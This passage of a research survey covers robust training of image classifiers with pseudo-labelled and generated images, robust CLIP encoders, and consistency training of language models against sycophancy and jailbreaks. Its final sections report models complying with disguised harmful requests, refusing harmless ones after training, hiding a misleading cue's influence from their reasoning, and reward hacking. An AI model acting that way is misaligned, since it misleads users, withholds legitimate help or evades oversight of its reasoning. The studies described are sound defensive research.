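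The SNORD ablation also suggests that wrong labels mainly harm the student's choice of class, rather than the stability of its answers. With the ordinary teacher, 57% of the test images that the CIFAR-10 student classified correctly were still classified correctly under AutoAttack (31.68 divided by 55.58). With the FixMatch teacher, the share was 61%. Had it stayed at 57%, the rise in clean accuracy alone would have lifted robust accuracy to about 45.5%, accounting for more than four fifths of the total gain. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives three quarters. This supports the explanation of Uesato and colleagues that an image with a wrong label still teaches the student to keep its answer stable. The ordinary teacher's student had low robust accuracy largely because it misclassified nearly half of the clean images.

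### A good teacher with few labelled images

The teacher can also be a model pretrained on other data. Ghosh and colleagues tested CLIP, a network trained on a large collection of internet images and text. It classified 86.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at every label count they tried. The student trained on the labelled CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 selected web images. The table gives the student's accuracy on clean images and under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments use a WRN-28-10.

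| Labelled images | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83.9% | 40.5% |
| 5,000 | 85.3% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 47.7% |
| 50,000 | 86.5% | 57.4% |

Robust accuracy is 17 points lower in the first row than in the last, although the teacher is equally accurate in every row. Clean accuracy falls by less than 3 points, so most of the loss is in stability, the reverse of what happens with a poor teacher. This is probably because Ghosh and colleagues held the number of unlabelled images constant and did not add the CIFAR-10 images whose labels they withheld. The student with 500 labels therefore trained on about half as many images as the one with 50,000, and nearly all of its images came from the web. In the experiments with SRST-AWR and SNORD, the images stayed in the training set when their labels were removed, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely fell.

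## Generated images and the selection of useful inputs

Most of the web images in the CIFAR-10 experiments came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators at MIT withdrew the collection in 2020 because it contained offensive images. Researchers have since turned to image generators, which can learn from the labelled training set alone and produce as many new images as computing time allows. Unless stated otherwise, the CIFAR-10 results below are for 50,000 labels and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

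### Training on generated images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, applied robust self-training to generated images. They trained an image generator on the labelled training set, gave each new image a hard pseudo-label from an ordinary classifier, and trained the robust network on batches that mix original and generated images in a fixed proportion. Their best generator was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a network that learns to remove noise from images and makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.4% to 60.7% under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted.

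With 100 million generated images, a WRN-70-16 reached 66.1% robust accuracy. The same architecture had reached 65.9% with RST's 500,000 web images, so matching that result took 200 times as many generated images. Clean accuracy was still 2.4 points lower, at 88.7%.

To measure the effect of wrong pseudo-labels, Gowal and colleagues replaced their labelling classifier, which was 95.7% accurate on test images, with one that was 74.5% accurate. With a million generated images, robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.2% for the WRN-28-10 and from 63.6% to 59.8% for the WRN-70-16. Both networks were still more robust than without generated images. As in the similar experiment of Uesato and colleagues, they also trained on many true labels, here all 50,000, which could help correct the errors from wrong pseudo-labels.

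A class-conditional generator makes the labelling classifier unnecessary, because the user chooses the class of each image and that class becomes its label. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, compared the two approaches using a newer diffusion model, EDM, and a million images. With class-conditional images, a WRN-28-10 reached 91.1% clean accuracy and 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 89.8% and 62.5% with pseudo-labels. Better labels may not explain the whole difference, because the class-conditional images were also slightly more realistic.

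### Why a generator that saw only the training set can help

The generator has no information that the robust network lacks. In the two-cloud model, its output would be useless because a generator fitted to n labelled points would centre its clouds on the learner's estimates, θ̂ₙ and −θ̂ₙ. Averaging any number of generated points would only give θ̂ₙ again. Collected points help in that model because they come from the true clouds.

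Neural networks make less efficient use of their data than this simple learner. They can fit nearly all 50,000 training images under attack and still fail on new ones, which leaves room for a generator to help by filling in the space between the training images. Gowal and colleagues prove that a robust network of unlimited capacity can reach the best possible robustness from generated images alone if three conditions hold:

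- The labelling classifier is right on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

The generator doesn't have to produce these images in the right proportions, although the proportions matter more for smaller networks. However, the third condition assumes that the generator has already learned to produce images beyond those in its training set.

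Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 DDPM images and looked for the most similar image to each among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The closest match was a training image in 29.3% of cases and a test image in 29.2%, which is some evidence that the generator was not simply copying its training images. For mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the closest match was a training image in 90.3% of cases. The comparison is only a rough guide because it measures similarity with the features of another network.

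Even crude images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled from it, which gave blurry patches of colour. When these made up a fifth of each batch, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose by 0.9 points.

Generated images also prevent robust overfitting. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 without them, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.4% at the best checkpoint to 45.3% at the end of training. With a million generated images, accuracy was 63.4% at the best checkpoint and 63.5% at the end. The images also raised accuracy at the best checkpoint by 9 points, so preventing the late decline is only part of their benefit.

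Generated images help much more when the generator was trained on more data. On TinyImageNet, a WRN-28-10 had an AutoAttack accuracy of 21.6% without generated images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while adding a million from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The ImageNet generator added information from outside the TinyImageNet training set, as collected images do.

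### Better generators and longer training

Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images; lower values are better. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from 20 to 5, FID rose from 1.8 to 35.5 and the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. However, a better FID does not always lead to higher robust accuracy. In the earlier study, images from StyleGAN2, another type of generator, had a better FID than DDPM images but gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy.

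Wang and colleagues also varied the number of images while keeping the length of training fixed:

| Generated images | none | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, WRN-28-10 | 54.4% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 64.5% |

The gains almost stop after 500,000 images, partly because training was short. Each run processed 20 million images, counting repeats, and 30% of these were originals. A run could therefore use at most 14 million generated images, leaving most of the 50 million unused. With 20 million generated images, larger batches and six times as many epochs, the same network reached 67.3%.

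Their best model, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million images, reached 70.7%. At the speeds they report, training took about two weeks on eight A100 graphics cards, and generating the images would take four and a half days on four of them.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how best to divide such a computing budget between the size of the network and the number of images. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with

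$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. B and E depend on the FID of the images, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. According to the fit, the best use of 100 times as much computation is a network about 9 times as large and 11 times as many images. According to a simpler fit for the worst images, most of the extra computation should go into the network, because additional images help less.

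By this standard, the WRN-70-16 was too large for its data. A WRN-82-8 with less than a third as many parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples, using 300 million distinct generated images, and it reached 73.7%. Another of their models reached 71.7% without any original images in its robust training, so the CIFAR-10 labels influenced it only through the generator.

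The table summarises the progress on CIFAR-10.

| Additional images | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (2020) | WRN-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 500,000 collected (2020) | WRN-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 100 million, DDPM (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million, EDM (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million, newer diffusion models (2024) | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

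### The current best result and its ceiling

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues first in its model list. MeanSparse, which takes a network of the same architecture and makes its features sparser after training, is second, with a robust accuracy of 73.1%. Bunzel gives 75.3% for the most robust entry, which is probably MeanSparse, since its clean accuracy matches the one Bunzel gives. Croce and colleagues look for the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, including attacks designed for a particular model, and one of these probably lowered MeanSparse's figure from the 75.3% measured with AutoAttack to 73.1%.

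*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier on generated images and also aligns the classifier's features with the internal features of a diffusion model. This improved robustness consistently on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

More computation alone is unlikely to bring robust accuracy close to 100%. The scaling laws predict that it levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best model used. This is a very long extrapolation, but a small human study gave a similar limit. Three volunteers from the research team correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the WRN-94-16. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

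Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, because the attack had removed the original object or turned it into something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. Three raters from the team are too few for a precise estimate, but the images cast doubt on the common assumption that an allowed change never alters the right answer. The theorem on robust self-training also depends on this assumption.

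### Choosing images near the decision boundary

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether robust training needs so many additional images. Their best method, which they call LCS-KM, keeps a small part of the collected or generated set and favours images near the boundary between classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to give every additional image a pseudo-label.
2. Record the features of each additional image in the classifier's penultimate layer, just before it computes the class scores.
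3. Group the features with k-means, which places a chosen number of cluster centres so that the images lie as close as possible to their nearest centre.
4. For each image, compute the gap d₂ − d₁ between its distances to the second-nearest and the nearest centre.
5. Fill a share β of the subset with the images that have the smallest gaps, and the rest with random images from the remainder.
6. Train a robust network with TRADES on the labelled images and this subset.

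The gap serves as a cheap substitute for the distance to the decision boundary, which would otherwise require an attack on every image. If h is an image's distance from the plane midway between its two nearest centres, and D is the distance between those centres, then

$$d_2 - d_1 = \frac{2hD}{d_1+d_2}$$

Suppose the centres are 4 units apart and an image is 1 unit from the plane midway between them. If the image lies on the line between the centres, its distances to them are 1 and 3, a gap of 2. If it lies 10 units from that line, its distances are about 10.0 and 10.4, a gap of only 0.4. The rule therefore also favours images that are far from every cluster, and these may not belong to any class. RST's selection had already removed most such images from the collected CIFAR-10 set, so the problem is smaller there.

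When 20% of a million generated CIFAR-10 images were kept, the best value of β, the fraction of kept images chosen for their position, was 0.4. This meant that 80,000 of the 200,000 images were chosen for their position and the other 120,000 were chosen at random. With larger values of β, the network overfitted to the boundary.

### Results with collected and generated images

The next two tables compare LCS-KM with random selection and with the full set. The CIFAR-10 network is a WRN-28-10 trained with 50,000 labels and tested at ε = 0.031 with 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. The SVHN network is a WRN-16-8 trained with 73,000 labels and tested at ε = 0.015 with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Times are for one A100 graphics card.

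The collected images are RST's 500,000 web images for CIFAR-10 and the 531,000 extra images for SVHN.

| Collected images used | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | 89.7% | 62.5% | 58.6% | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 87.1% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LCS-KM 20% | 88.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 |
| SVHN, all | 97.1% | 86.0% | 75.3% | 8.4 |
| SVHN, random 10% | 95.3% | 82.0% | 73.0% | 3.3 |
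| SVHN, LCS-KM 10% | 96.1% | 86.3% | 75.2% | 3.9 |

The generated sets each contain a million DDPM images. The times in this table leave out the time needed to generate them.

| Generated images used | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | 85.7% | 61.8% | 58.4% | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LCS-KM 20% | 85.5% | 60.2% | 57.2% | 15.3 |
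| SVHN, all | 97.4% | 86.3% | 75.2% | 17.4 |
| SVHN, random 10% | 95.6% | 83.6% | 72.4% | 3.3 |
| SVHN, LCS-KM 10% | 96.6% | 86.6% | 74.8% | 4.2 |

On CIFAR-10, training on a fifth of the images, selected by LCS-KM, gave accuracy under AutoAttack within about a point of training on the full set, while a random fifth lost more than 4 points. On SVHN, a tenth of the images worked almost as well as the full set. Ghosh and colleagues report in their conference abstract that total running time fell by a factor of three to four. That matches the results for generated images, but with collected images the factor is about two.

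A further test on chest X-rays used a ResNet-18, ε = 0.1 and a 20-step PGD attack. With a tenth of the unlabelled images, robust accuracy was 56% when LCS-KM chose the images and 53% when they were chosen at random. The test set has only about 170 images, so the difference amounts to five X-rays and could easily be chance.

### Where the saved time comes from

An epoch is 50,000 images in every training run, regardless of the dataset's size. It therefore takes as long with a subset as with the full set, and subsets save time because training stops after fewer epochs. On CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with the subsets, 200 with all the collected images and 400 with all the generated ones.

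To check whether the full set needs this much training, they also stopped it after 100 epochs, with the same stepwise reduction of the learning rate:

| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Collected | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| LCS-KM 20%, 100 epochs | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| All images, 100 epochs | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| All images, 200 or 400 epochs | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| All images, 200 or 400 epochs, cosine schedule | 59.8% | 59.9% |

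With collected images, stopping early without selection saves as much training time as selection does, and the results differ by only 0.2 points. With generated images, selection improves the result by 1.3 points for the same length of training. In the last row, a smoother learning-rate schedule improves the full-data models and widens their lead over the subsets to 2.0 and 2.7 points. So on CIFAR-10, the method mainly reduces the number of images to store. There is no such comparison for SVHN.

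Another way to save time with generated images is to avoid generating those that would be discarded. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned a DDPM with an extra loss term that rewards small gaps between d₂ and d₁, using cluster centres from the labelled images. They then generated only 200,000 images, some with the original DDPM to keep the set varied. A WRN-28-10 trained with these images reached 85.7% clean accuracy and 57.4% under AutoAttack, about the same as with LCS-KM. The whole process, including generation and selection, took 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 hours for LCS-KM and 61.0 hours for the full set. Too much fine-tuning made the images harder to recognise and lowered robust accuracy.

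### Useful inputs with unreliable labels

An attack can change a network's answer only if the image lies close enough to the decision boundary. Images far from the boundary contribute little to the smoothness loss because the network's answers on them are already stable. Its answers are unstable on images near the boundary, so a network of limited size may do better if training concentrates on those.

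These boundary images also have the least reliable pseudo-labels, because the teacher gives two classes similar probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, 45% of the images it rates 55% cat and 40% dog will get the wrong hard label. In the two-cloud model, a point with that error rate is worth a hundredth of a correctly labelled one. Boundary images can still be useful to a network trained with TRADES, because the stability term doesn't depend on the label.

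Wrong labels did little harm on SVHN. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the 10% subset its true labels, accuracy under 100-step PGD stayed at 86.3% and clean accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7%. But SVHN is an easy case, since RST's teacher mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra images. The web images for CIFAR-10 have no true labels, so the same test can't be run on them.

It is also uncertain whether closeness to the boundary explains the results. Ghosh and colleagues also tried the most direct way to find images near the boundary, which is to choose those with the lowest confidence. With 20% of the collected CIFAR-10 images, this gave 54.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, hardly better than the 54.2% from random selection and well below the 57.8% from LCS-KM. They suggest that networks are often overconfident and that the lowest-confidence images include many noisy outliers, while k-means accounts for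 how the images are distributed. If so, a good spread of images may matter as much as their distance from the boundary.

Others have done the opposite and kept the images classified with the highest confidence. Carmon and colleagues did this with web images, and Wang and colleagues kept the top million of five million generated images. Selecting for high confidence helps to remove irrelevant images, which are harmful in the two-cloud model, and makes wrong labels rarer. The two rules can also be applied in sequence. For the collected CIFAR-10 images, LCS-KM chose among images that had already passed RST's confidence test. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues compared the two rules on the same set of images.

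## A model's own clean outputs as targets: image encoders and language models

Ghosh and colleagues used the pretrained network CLIP as a teacher for a CIFAR-10 classifier. CLIP itself is easy to attack, and many larger systems depend on it, so others have tried to make it robust. Nobody has labels for everything CLIP can recognise, but the original network gives useful outputs on clean images, so a copy can learn to give the same outputs on attacked versions of those images. Language models can learn in a similar way to ignore misleading additions to a prompt. In both cases the teacher is the model before robust training, and its targets are fixed.

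### CLIP and the label-based method TeCoA

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the specific classes. It embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

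The first robust version of CLIP, TeCoA, used labels. It comes from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) and applies ordinary adversarial training to the image encoder, using the image's similarity to each class sentence as the score for that class. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The loss involves only the classes of ImageNet, the labelled training set, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change the length freely, even though LLaVA and similar systems use it.

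### The FARE loss

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. Let φ₀ be the original image encoder and φ the copy in training. The loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

As in UAT-FT, the output on an attacked image has to match a fixed target, but here the target is an embedding, not a class. The clean image is also an allowed input, so a low loss keeps the clean output close to the original. As with fixed pseudo-labels, a model that gives the same output for every image cannot reach zero loss.

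Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any sentence changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the original embedding. If that length is 10 and the embedding moves by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The bound holds even for sentences describing classes absent from the training images.

FARE's training used ImageNet photographs without the labels and ran for two epochs, with 10 steps of PGD and a budget of 2/255 or 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. TeCoA moved the embeddings far from the originals even on clean validation images, with a mean squared distance of 293, compared with 48 for FARE, when both were trained at 4/255. Under a 100-step attack at 4/255, the distance was 335 for TeCoA, 82 for FARE and 904 for the original encoder.

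### Zero-shot classification

The table compares ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. TeCoA used all the ImageNet labels and FARE used none. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255 under the two PGD variants from AutoAttack.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 73.1 / 0.0 / 0.0% |
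| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3% | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6% | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3% | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3% | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4% |

On ImageNet, the labels help a great deal, and TeCoA is far more robust. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy, but how the two compare under attack depends on the attack budget. FARE's half-point lead in the last column at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which every encoder's clean accuracy is close to chance. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. The lead at 2/255 does not depend on PCAM.

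FARE's advantage is mostly in clean accuracy. Under attack at 4/255, the FARE encoder trained at that budget keeps about 53% of its correct answers on the 13 datasets, while TeCoA keeps 59%. FARE's clean accuracy still fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, slightly below TeCoA's. This is probably because ImageNet consists mainly of ordinary photographs, so training on it did little to keep the embeddings of satellite images from changing.

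The TeCoA encoders in the table are retrained versions, because the original work used a smaller network and a two-step attack. The retraining used the FARE settings, which had improved TeCoA on the smaller network, raising its clean ImageNet accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3% and its robust accuracy at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used the same settings for its TeCoA baseline.

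### Captions and questions about images

Schlarmann and colleagues then replaced only the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B. In the table, CIDEr measures how well a caption agrees with human-written captions, and it can exceed 100. The second figure in each cell is the result at 4/255 under a series of 100-step PGD attacks against several reference answers.

| Encoder and training budget | COCO captions, CIDEr | VQAv2 questions, accuracy |
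|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 / 30.3 | 66.9% / 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7% / 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% |

FARE's clean results are better than TeCoA's throughout, as expected if the language model depends on the embeddings staying where they were. With TeCoA, LLaVA also more often described objects that were not in the picture. Even the best robust encoder loses more than half its caption score under attack.

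An attacker may instead want the system to output a specific sentence, such as false financial advice. With 10,000 steps per image, this attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder, even at 2/255, and in none against either encoder trained at 4/255. At 2/255, testing with only 500 steps would have made the original encoder look partly robust, because the attack then succeeded in just 59% of attempts.

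### Successors to FARE

Several successors try to preserve more clean accuracy. *LORE* (2025) found that FARE-style training becomes unstable early on at large budgets and substantially lowers clean accuracy. It explicitly limits how far clean embeddings may drift, which improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Other methods change what the copy must preserve. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods like FARE, which match the original model's features, from PMG-AFT, which matches its predictions, and AdvFLYP, which matches both. Its own method uses the text encoder's responses to adapt the limit on drift to each image. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a TeCoA-type and a FARE-type encoder together with a third one, all starting from the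 same CLIP weights.

The gains over FARE can be small. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tested its encoder in LLaVA at 8/255. Its average caption score under attack was 1.8 CIDEr points higher than FARE's, and its average question-answering accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher.

Another approach replaces the original CLIP encoder with a larger network that has already been adversarially trained at scale. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) puts two such encoders, with 632 million and 1 billion parameters, into LLaVA and compares them with FARE's encoder, which has 304 million, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of size. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that large robust encoders keep much of CLIP's zero-shot ability, and attributes this to adversarial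 pretraining on image–text pairs from the web. That training needs captions and far more computation than two epochs of FARE.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied the FARE loss to CLIP's text encoder. Text has no pixel values, so its method, LEAF, limits the attacker to changing one character. At each training step, the attack tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position where the space moves the embedding most, and then tries 50 random characters there. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, LEAF raised accuracy under a more thorough one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%.

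Changing a single letter can turn one word into another, in which case the original embedding is no longer the right target. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such changes in training, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Banning edits that create new English words avoided most of the loss.

### Consistency training of language models

Language models often give a wrong answer because the user seems to favour it (sycophancy). They may also comply with a harmful request that they would refuse without the surrounding text (a jailbreak). In both cases the model usually responds well to the same prompt without the user's hint or the jailbreak text, so that response can serve as the target when training on the full prompt.

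Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the output-based version, BCT. The model first responds to the plain prompt x. It then learns to produce the same response y when the prompt has a misleading addition, x′:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x'),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\,|\,x)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the weights before training. This is the loss of UAT-FT with a whole response in place of a class.

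Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which the user suggests an answer. Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. After training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own responses to plain prompts. On eight other kinds of misleading prompt, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27, and to 38 in the control model. Training made almost no difference when the misleading feature was the order of the options.

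Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added an activation-based version, ACT, which is closer to FARE. It matches the network's internal activations h at every layer ℓ and at selected positions t in the prompt:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\,\big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x')-h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big\|^2$$

ACT trains only on the positions in the final stretch of text that the two prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. It uses no responses.

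Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the plain prompt into the model while it processed the misleading one. This raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%, less than half as large an increase.

### Sycophancy and out-of-date targets

The next table shows the share of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on the unaltered questions. Both are measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. "Older targets" means fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the earlier study.

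| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% / 61.0% | 67.8% / 81.4% | 86.0% / 90.3% |
| Older targets | 61.8% / 52.8% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 81.4% / 66.4% |
| BCT | 61.7% / 61.6% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% |
| ACT | 64.0% / 58.6% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Gemma models trained with BCT resisted suggestions about as well as those trained with ACT. They lost little or no ordinary ability, except for the smallest model when trained with ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly resistant, so it had less room to improve, and it lost 1.2 points of accuracy with BCT and 2.5 with ACT.

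With the older targets, Gemini lost 24 points of accuracy and became more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which targets go out of date. Training on a weaker model's responses can make a stronger model's answers worse, which they call capability staleness. Specification staleness occurs when the developer has changed its guidelines since the responses were written, so that training enforces the old policy. The right response to a borderline request can change with the guidelines, unlike the label on a photograph of a dog. BCT avoids both problems by generating new targets from each model just before training it, though the targets then stay fixed.

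The evidence on capability staleness is mixed. In the jailbreak experiments, the older targets came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the loss was much smaller, with MMLU accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with BCT on the three models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from Gemini 2.5 Flash in style and origin as well as ability, so age alone may not explain the large loss.

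### Resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmless requests

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The table shows the share of requests each model answered, first for disguised harmful requests from the ClearHarm test and then for harmless but suspicious-looking requests from WildJailbreak. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses.

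| Training | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% / 97.1% | 67.8% / 98.1% |
| Older targets | 6.1% / 69.9% | 11.2% / 87.5% |
| BCT | 11.0% / 89.4% | 2.9% / 73.1% |
| ACT | 56.3% / 100.0% | 52.2% / 95.2% |

BCT stops far more jailbreaks than ACT but makes Gemini refuse about a quarter of these harmless requests. This resembles the drop in clean accuracy in image classifiers. All the training targets are refusals, so a model that refused everything would match them, just as a constant classifier has no smoothness loss. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but they did not test this. The figures for harmless requests are also imprecise because that test has only 105 prompts.

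BCT and ACT change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. Combining them on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found larger differences on other problems. BCT completely removed the effect of attacks that supply the beginning of the model's reply, while the activation-based losses gave almost no training signal. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed-sounding text after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. BCT nearly eliminated this, but all three activation-based methods made it worse.

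### Where the likeness to image classifiers ends

Consistency training of language models has no perturbation budget. A misleading addition to a prompt can have any length and content, and no simple distance measure separates additions that should change the response from those that should not. The results therefore apply to prompts like those tested, and there is no equivalent of robust accuracy at a stated ε.

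BCT and ACT also train on a fixed set of prompts prepared beforehand, whereas FARE and LEAF search for a new attack at every step. In this respect, BCT and ACT are closer to data augmentation. Irpan and colleagues tested the trained models on some kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training set, which is useful evidence of generalisation, but they did not optimise new attacks against those models. Image classifiers trained against weak attacks have often failed when new attacks were optimised for them.

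A response also contains more than a class label does, and copying all of it can have side effects. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that when a misleading cue still changed the model's answer after BCT, the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning much less often than before training. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so training discourages mentioning the cue even when it still influences the answer, which makes that influence harder to detect.

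Their alternative trains the model to pick the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it, and doesn't constrain the wording of responses. If the model picks that answer on 40% of attempts with the cue and 5% without, reinforcement learning pushes the 40% towards 5%. This reduced sycophancy on kinds of cue not used in training as much as BCT did in Llama 3.1 8B, and more than BCT did in GPT-OSS 20B, without significantly reducing mentions of the cue. It needed only 64 training questions, but 256 sampled responses for each.

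In both settings, the student copies the teacher's faults. FARE stayed slightly below the original CLIP on ImageNet, while TeCoA, which used the true labels, rose above it. In a language model, the copied fault can be the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in the jailbreak experiments by discarding plain prompts that the model did not refuse, so the filter still depends on a human judgement about good behaviour.

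Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested models they had fine-tuned to behave badly. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and BCT by 10.0, although the BCT result varied so much between runs that it could be chance. Both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, ACT by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

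Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that take much the same form across prompts and weakens those that vary. In their data, sycophantic responses did follow a more rigid pattern than reward hacking, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The effect on sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Across their methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.
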